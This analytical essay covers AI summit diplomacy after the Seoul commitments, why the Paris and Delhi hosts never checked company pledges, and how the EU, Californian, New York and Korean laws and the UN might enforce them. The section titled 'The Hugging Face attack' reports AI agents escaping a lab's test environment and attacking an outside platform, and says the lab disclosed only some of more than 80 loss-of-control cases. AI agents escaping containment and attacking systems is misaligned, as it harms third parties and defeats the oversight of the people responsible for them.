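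The United States could still have had influence through that hope. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions a report in The Times that it had asked for the Paris statement to omit existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The adopted text refers to the UN and to sustainability several times, so France evidently didn't give way on everything. It doesn't mention existential risk, but neither did the draft of 30 January. None of the three reported conditions concerned checking company pledges.

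The United States seems to have been willing to sign the Delhi text only because it obliged nobody to do anything. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. A stocktake could be voluntary and need no new body, so Washington might accept one, but nobody is known to have asked. If India assumed Washington would refuse, the American position kept a mechanism out without Washington having to veto it.

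Britain's behaviour is harder to explain. It said it declined to sign in Paris because the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and neglected hard questions of national security. A year later it signed the Delhi declaration, which offers no more clarity about governance and barely mentions earlier work on risk, so a desire for something stronger does not easily explain its refusal in Paris. It may have preferred to stay close to the United States, although it gave a different reason. The British government keeps the official list of Seoul signatories, but there is no sign that it asked for a public review at either summit.

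### More governments, weaker promises

References to AI safety fell to zero as the number of signatories grew from Seoul to Paris to Delhi, but the earlier summits suggest that new members don't necessarily lower what everyone can accept. Singh and colleagues found 15 references in the Bletchley declaration, which was signed by the EU and 28 countries, including China. Seoul had about a third as many parties and almost the same number of references.

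Most of the newcomers also had little apparent reason to object to a stocktake of company pledges. Chile and Kenya, for example, have no companies among the Seoul signatories that it could embarrass. Only six governments have companies that signed the Seoul commitments, and all six signed the Delhi declaration, the first since Seoul to have the support of every such government. But wider membership also brought in the Chinese and Emirati governments, whose companies include most of the signatories without a framework.

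The desire for a large number of signatories may also have kept these mechanisms out, because a government that wants as many as possible has a reason to remove anything that could put a country off. India's government delayed the Delhi declaration by a day to maximise the number of signatories, according to Free Malaysia Today, and countries were still joining after the release. That report lists 86 countries, while the Indian foreign ministry's list has 90. The government would have had little reason to add a clause in that final week that might upset Washington or Beijing.

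The EU was cautious, as were governments that dislike regulation. According to Bertuzzi, it planned to sign the declaration but not to back India's new initiatives, partly because it wanted to avoid tension with an important trading partner. Its objection to bodies that duplicate the UN's could also apply to a summit secretariat.

The Paris summit showed that weak wording doesn't guarantee signatures. Critics called France's statement empty, yet the United States and Britain still didn't sign it. Both signed India's text, which was weaker still, so hosts probably concluded that France hadn't removed enough from its statement.

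### Companies with money to spend

No public document shows a company lobbying either host against a stocktake. It is reasonable to suspect that companies preferred flexible promises, because that is what they signed in Seoul and again in Delhi, but this doesn't prove that they blocked anything.

Hosts had a reason not to annoy the signatory companies. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. According to Nolan, Microsoft had committed $17.5 billion to India the year before, and OpenAI and Anthropic announced Indian partnerships or offices around the summit. A minister about to share a stage with a chief executive won't want to begin by asking about an overdue document. But this pressure was smaller than the $200 billion total would imply, because the largest pledges came from two Indian conglomerates,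 Reliance and Adani, which are not Seoul signatories.

The simplest stocktake, a list, would also have suited many of the companies present. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could have pointed to their frameworks and left others to explain themselves. A review of paragraph IV would have been less comfortable for the four companies that have weakened or voided their promises to pause. Companies' resistance therefore better explains why there was no serious outside review than why there was no list.

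Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP that the wide support for the Delhi declaration, especially from the United States, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". That inference is fair because the declaration contains no obligations, but the 90 governments that supported it may also have had other reasons, such as an interest in cheaper access to AI.

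Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, offered Perrigo a less conspiratorial explanation. Companies develop frontier AI almost entirely in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, so other governments have little leverage over how they do it. This explains why a summit in Delhi couldn't threaten OpenAI with serious consequences, but not its failure to publish a table.

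### Nobody's file

The lack of a secretariat probably affected what hosts felt obliged to do more than what they knew. India co-chaired the Paris summit, so its officials were present when the Seoul deadline passed and didn't need a secretariat to tell them about it. But nobody was responsible for putting the subject on their agenda, so they could leave it off without making a decision that anyone would have to defend.

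Outside groups might have supplied the pressure instead, but several turned away from the summits after Paris. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that trying to steer Delhi back to Bletchley's goals would be a mistake, because it would mix up separate problems and weaken the results on all of them. He wanted a dedicated process for the security risks of the most advanced models. DGA Group reports that safety researchers were looking to other gatherings, including ones with more Chinese participation. This may well have been a sensible use of their time, but it left fewer people asking India to check whether earlier pledges had been kept.

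The best-supported explanation is that the hosts, who wrote the first drafts, had other interests and inherited no duty to review earlier pledges. On this account, American hostility and the desire for many signatories then gave every other government a reason not to add such a duty.

### The hosts' case

France and India considered their agendas proper work for the summits because they thought the early meetings had concentrated on the worries of a few rich countries, while most governments wanted something else from AI. Singh and colleagues, of the think tank Carnegie India, argue that the questions India raised have material consequences for much of the world: who controls the computing power, whether AI works in languages other than English, and whether useful systems reach poor and remote places. Rules written mainly by the leading developers could entrench their advantage.

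The hosts could also point to practical results. Paris launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest projects, with an initial $400 million. India announced plans to expand its public computing capacity to 100,000 specialised chips by the end of 2026. eTrade for all published an argument that Paris succeeded because it moved the debate from distant risks to innovation and the public good. Some of the work also helps with safety. According to DGA Group, the Delhi pledge on languages is meant to extend safety testing to more of them, which matters to people who use AI in languages that developers hardly test.

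A discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment includes a defence of the broader agenda as "not a dilution" of AI safety but a way to build a version that the rest of the world can join. Its reply to the complaint that nobody enforces summit pledges is that international progress looks messy from the inside, as it did with the eradication of smallpox, the reduction of nuclear weapons and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

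Smallpox eradication, nuclear arms reduction and the Montreal Protocol are good examples, but they support the case for holding countries to their pledges. All three efforts were slow and untidy, and all three included checks. Independent commissions checked countries' claims to be free of smallpox before the World Health Organization accepted them. The main nuclear reduction treaties provided for inspections. Parties to the Montreal Protocol report every year on the chemicals they make and use, and restrict trade in them with countries outside the treaty.

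In *AI Action Summit*, Access Now also complains that France invited few civil society organisations, especially from the global majority, to the official event and gave the platform to technology companies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the omission of catastrophic risks from the Paris declaration "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. He was gentler about Delhi, telling AFP that the most important thing was "that there are any commitments at all" and that he hoped governments would make them binding.

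The hosts had a persuasive case for widening the agenda, but they could have checked old pledges too, because a stocktake wouldn't have displaced the sessions on farming, health or languages. India's own projects could also benefit from one. Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* (2026) quotes the summit's organisers promising to move "toward concrete, measurable impact". Yet the Trusted AI Commons had not launched publicly when DGA Group wrote about the summit that month, and only 25 countries and organisations had endorsed the charter on access to AI resources. If nobody reports on these projects in Geneva, the governments that wanted them most will have no official record of what they received.

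## Whether law or the United Nations should do the work instead

Someone could accept every criticism of the Seoul commitments and still think repairing them is a waste of effort, because if a promise not to release a dangerous model matters, governments should write it into law. A legislature can require companies to report, give an agency power to check the reports, and set fines larger than the gain from cheating. A summit has no investigators or courts, and its host changes each time. A minister who has just announced a new pledge may also feel less pressure to pass a bill.

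This is the most serious objection to all five remedies, and it has grown stronger since 2024. On 21 May 2024, the day the companies made the Seoul commitments, EU ministers gave final approval to the AI Act. Laws on the most powerful models have since taken effect in California and South Korea, and New York's will take effect on 1 January 2027.

### What is now binding

The laws pick out powerful models mainly by the number of computing operations a company uses to train them.

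| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Closest Seoul promises | I to IV: assess and reduce risks, and don't go ahead if they stay too high | Preamble and VII: publish a safety framework and be open about following it | The same | I and III: assess and reduce risks |
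| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 22 January 2026 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| Enforcement so far | Requests for information | Apparently no case under this law | A registration portal and an enforcement unit | The government promised at least a year without fines |

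The European rules come closest to the Seoul text. Companies with models above the threshold must test them, reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how. Signing it is voluntary, but gives a company a simpler way to show that it obeys the law. Signatories write a safety framework and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is nearly the same as paragraph IV of the Seoul text, except that a regulator can question the company's judgment.

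The code requires less public disclosure than the Seoul pledge, however. Companies send the full framework to the European Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only where that is necessary to deal with the risks. Mistral signed the code, so it could have a framework on file with the Office without having published the one it promised in Seoul.

The Commission has only been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines since 2 August 2026 (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent companies its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But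 the procedural rules for fines were still a draft in October (Rijo 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*), and the Commission has not announced a fine. Models that were on the market before August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027.

SB 53 lets companies write most of their own rules and then holds them to those rules. A developer with a model above the threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. It must not make materially false statements about its compliance with the framework. It also sends the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which resembles the confidential reporting in paragraph VII. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving government bodies the power to verify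 their claims.

SB 53 still lets a company rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law thus contains the same escape clause as the Seoul preamble. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy, which used to contain the promise to pause, as voluntary. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping that promise, though the law was already in force.

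The fine is also small. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.005%, while the European maximum would be $600 million.

New York's law is similar. It requires large developers to register with a new state office, publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The public won't be able to request those reports under the state's public records law. In November the attorney general set up a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws together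 because all of them rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

### The Hugging Face attack

The first big test came in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) got out of OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

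California's new law, SB 53, did not cover the attack. State officials said it fell below the threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. For the most part, the law requires reports only of incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the state should have adopted his stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. When SB 53 passed, Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill had lost some of its safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them.

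The EU did no better at first. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

When California did act, it used older laws, suing OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control while failing "to comply with its own internal policies". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had disclosed only 27 cases. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*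 (2026), the company replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found.

The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as a single violation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The requests for court orders and the surrender of profits are more threatening.

The suit is relevant to summit pledges because it is based on a company's public assurances. A few days earlier, four advocacy groups filed a broader suit under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) targets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. If these cases succeed, a lawyer could bring a similar one over a promise made in Seoul. A court would need to know exactly what the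 company promised and whether it kept the promise, so clearer wording and an official record would help, but the prospect of being sued would give companies another reason to keep the wording vague.

A promise can remain ambiguous even when a law backs it. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework seemed to require. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards didn't apply to that model.

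### Which law covers which signatory

The laws don't name companies, and most companies don't publish how much computing power they use, so some of the entries below are informed guesses.

| Seoul signatories | EU duties on severe risks | California and New York | Home country's law on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Yes | Yes | State laws only |
| Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA | If a model passes the threshold | Enough revenue, but depends on the model | State laws only |
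| Inflection AI, Magic | Probably not | Probably not | State laws only |
| Mistral AI | If a model passes the threshold | Probably not | EU AI Act |
| Cohere | If a model passes the threshold | Probably not | None |
| Naver, Samsung Electronics | Only for a large enough model offered in the EU | Probably not | AI Basic Act, but their models are probably too small |
| 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI | Only for a large enough model offered in the EU | Probably not | Registration and content rules, but no duty to publish a safety framework |
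| G42, Technology Innovation Institute | Only for a large enough model offered in the EU | Probably not | None |

Nine of the twenty signatories had signed the code's chapter on safety when the Commission published its list in August 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still binds it. None of the Chinese, Korean or Emirati signatories was on the list.

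The thresholds explain many of the gaps. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for every parameter the model uses, multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Take an invented model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²⁴

This falls just short of the European threshold and is about a fourteenth of the American and Korean one. A developer that builds efficient models could therefore produce quite a capable one without triggering any of the four laws. The Commission can designate a smaller model as risky enough to count, but the designation isn't automatic.

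That leaves nine signatories that probably have no binding duty about severe risks anywhere: Inflection, Magic, the two Korean firms, the three Chinese firms and the two from the Emirates. Five of these nine, along with Mistral, make up the six companies that METR lists as never having published a framework. The law is strongest where the pledge had already led companies to publish one.

### Does this rescue the summits?

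Defenders of summit accountability could argue that summits are needed to cover the nine companies the law misses. All twenty signatories did make the same promise, but five of those nine did not produce a framework. At a stocktake, they would at least be asked about this in front of ministers, but they couldn't be made to answer. A law can shut a company out of a market. If the EU designated one of Zhipu's models, Zhipu would have to comply or stop offering it there, which would be more likely to change its behaviour than a blank entry in a table.

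Law can also apply to companies that didn't sign the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, aren't signatories, so even a perfect review of the commitments wouldn't cover them. The AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in Europe.

Still, the missing laws may take years or never come, and existing laws aren't entirely secure either. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A cheap public list is worth having in the meantime, particularly to cover Chinese and Emirati companies, as long as nobody uses it to justify delaying legislation.

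The case for common standards is a bit better. If thieves copied the weights of a frontier model, a company that had signed the European code would have to tell the AI Office within five days. In California and New York, the theft would count as a critical incident only if it led to death or injury. Governments could use a summit to agree on one definition, though they don't strictly need a summit for that, because lawmakers copy each other. Ziosi notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Keshav Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already run. But this copying has happened among American states and is less likely to extend to Beijing or Abu Dhabi.

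The case for using the summits is much stronger for governments' own pledges. No court will hear a complaint that governments failed to produce the risk thresholds they promised in Seoul. The AI Act and SB 53 bind companies, not the ministers who signed a declaration. Only other governments can ask about the failure, at a summit or another meeting they all attend.

The two approaches also compete less than the objection implies. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack, so a company can take part in voluntary schemes and still support a stricter law. An official list of broken promises would also help legislators who want to show that voluntary promises weren't enough. The objection is right about paragraph IV, though, because a rule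 that also bound Anthropic's competitors would address Anthropic's reason for dropping the pause, and a stocktake can't do that.

### The United Nations

The UN is the obvious global alternative. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to all member states, first held in Geneva in July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who give the Dialogue summaries of the evidence on AI's risks and benefits.

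Neither the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance nor its scientific panel on AI can hold a company to a pledge. The Dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs instead of a negotiated agreement, and the panel's reports are supposed to inform policy without recommending any. The General Assembly also limited both to civilian AI.

During the General Assembly's meetings in September 2025, three research and advocacy groups, including CeSIA, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, with robust enforcement. This went further than the Partnership on AI's plan to follow up on summit pledges at UN-linked meetings. The deadline is less than four weeks away, and governments have not reached an agreement.

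At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted it to include credible and independent oversight. He suggested that governments start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that companies must be held accountable too. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said people trust because governments "acted to hold their makers to account", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

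The case for the UN is mostly about membership and permanence. All six governments with Seoul signatories are members, including China and the Emirates. China prefers the UN to clubs of rich countries, so it would find a question from the UN harder to dismiss. The UN has permanent staff and doesn't depend on a host's enthusiasm. The common baselines, agreed methods of checking and independent overseer that Guterres described would also supply most of what the Seoul text lacks.

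His record shows how slow this route can be. In 2023 he asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026 banning weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In a speech to the Security Council in November 2026, he was still asking them to start negotiating one. Diplomats had been discussing the subject in Geneva since 2014. The forum there works by consensus, so a few military powers can delay the rest.

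The Secretary-General also won't be in office to pursue the AI framework. His term ends on 31 December 2026, five and a half weeks after he asked for it, and nobody knows how much his successor will care about it.

The American position is probably the bigger obstacle. The General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States voting against. In September, Trump showed the approach his administration prefers by bringing together leading executives to sign an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Other governments could agree on a framework without the United States, but if it didn't cover American companies, it would leave out most frontier AI development.

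Widening the membership also changes what is discussed, as it did in Delhi. The Barbados summit was about AI safety, yet it ended with a call for governments and companies to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants wanted shared regional pools of chips as well as an initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Poorer countries have good reason to ask for investment, but negotiating over both capacity and safety will take longer than negotiating over safety frameworks alone.

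Companies can attend the Dialogue, but it has no list of company pledges, and only governments can join a treaty. A UN framework would therefore apply to Mistral or Zhipu through French or Chinese law, which each government would still have to pass and enforce.

The UN could do a smaller job much sooner. An office like the one that runs the Global Compact could maintain the Seoul list between summits without a treaty, and companies could report to it even if their governments disapproved of the UN's role. Reporting would be voluntary, though, and American companies might hesitate to do it for fear of annoying the White House.
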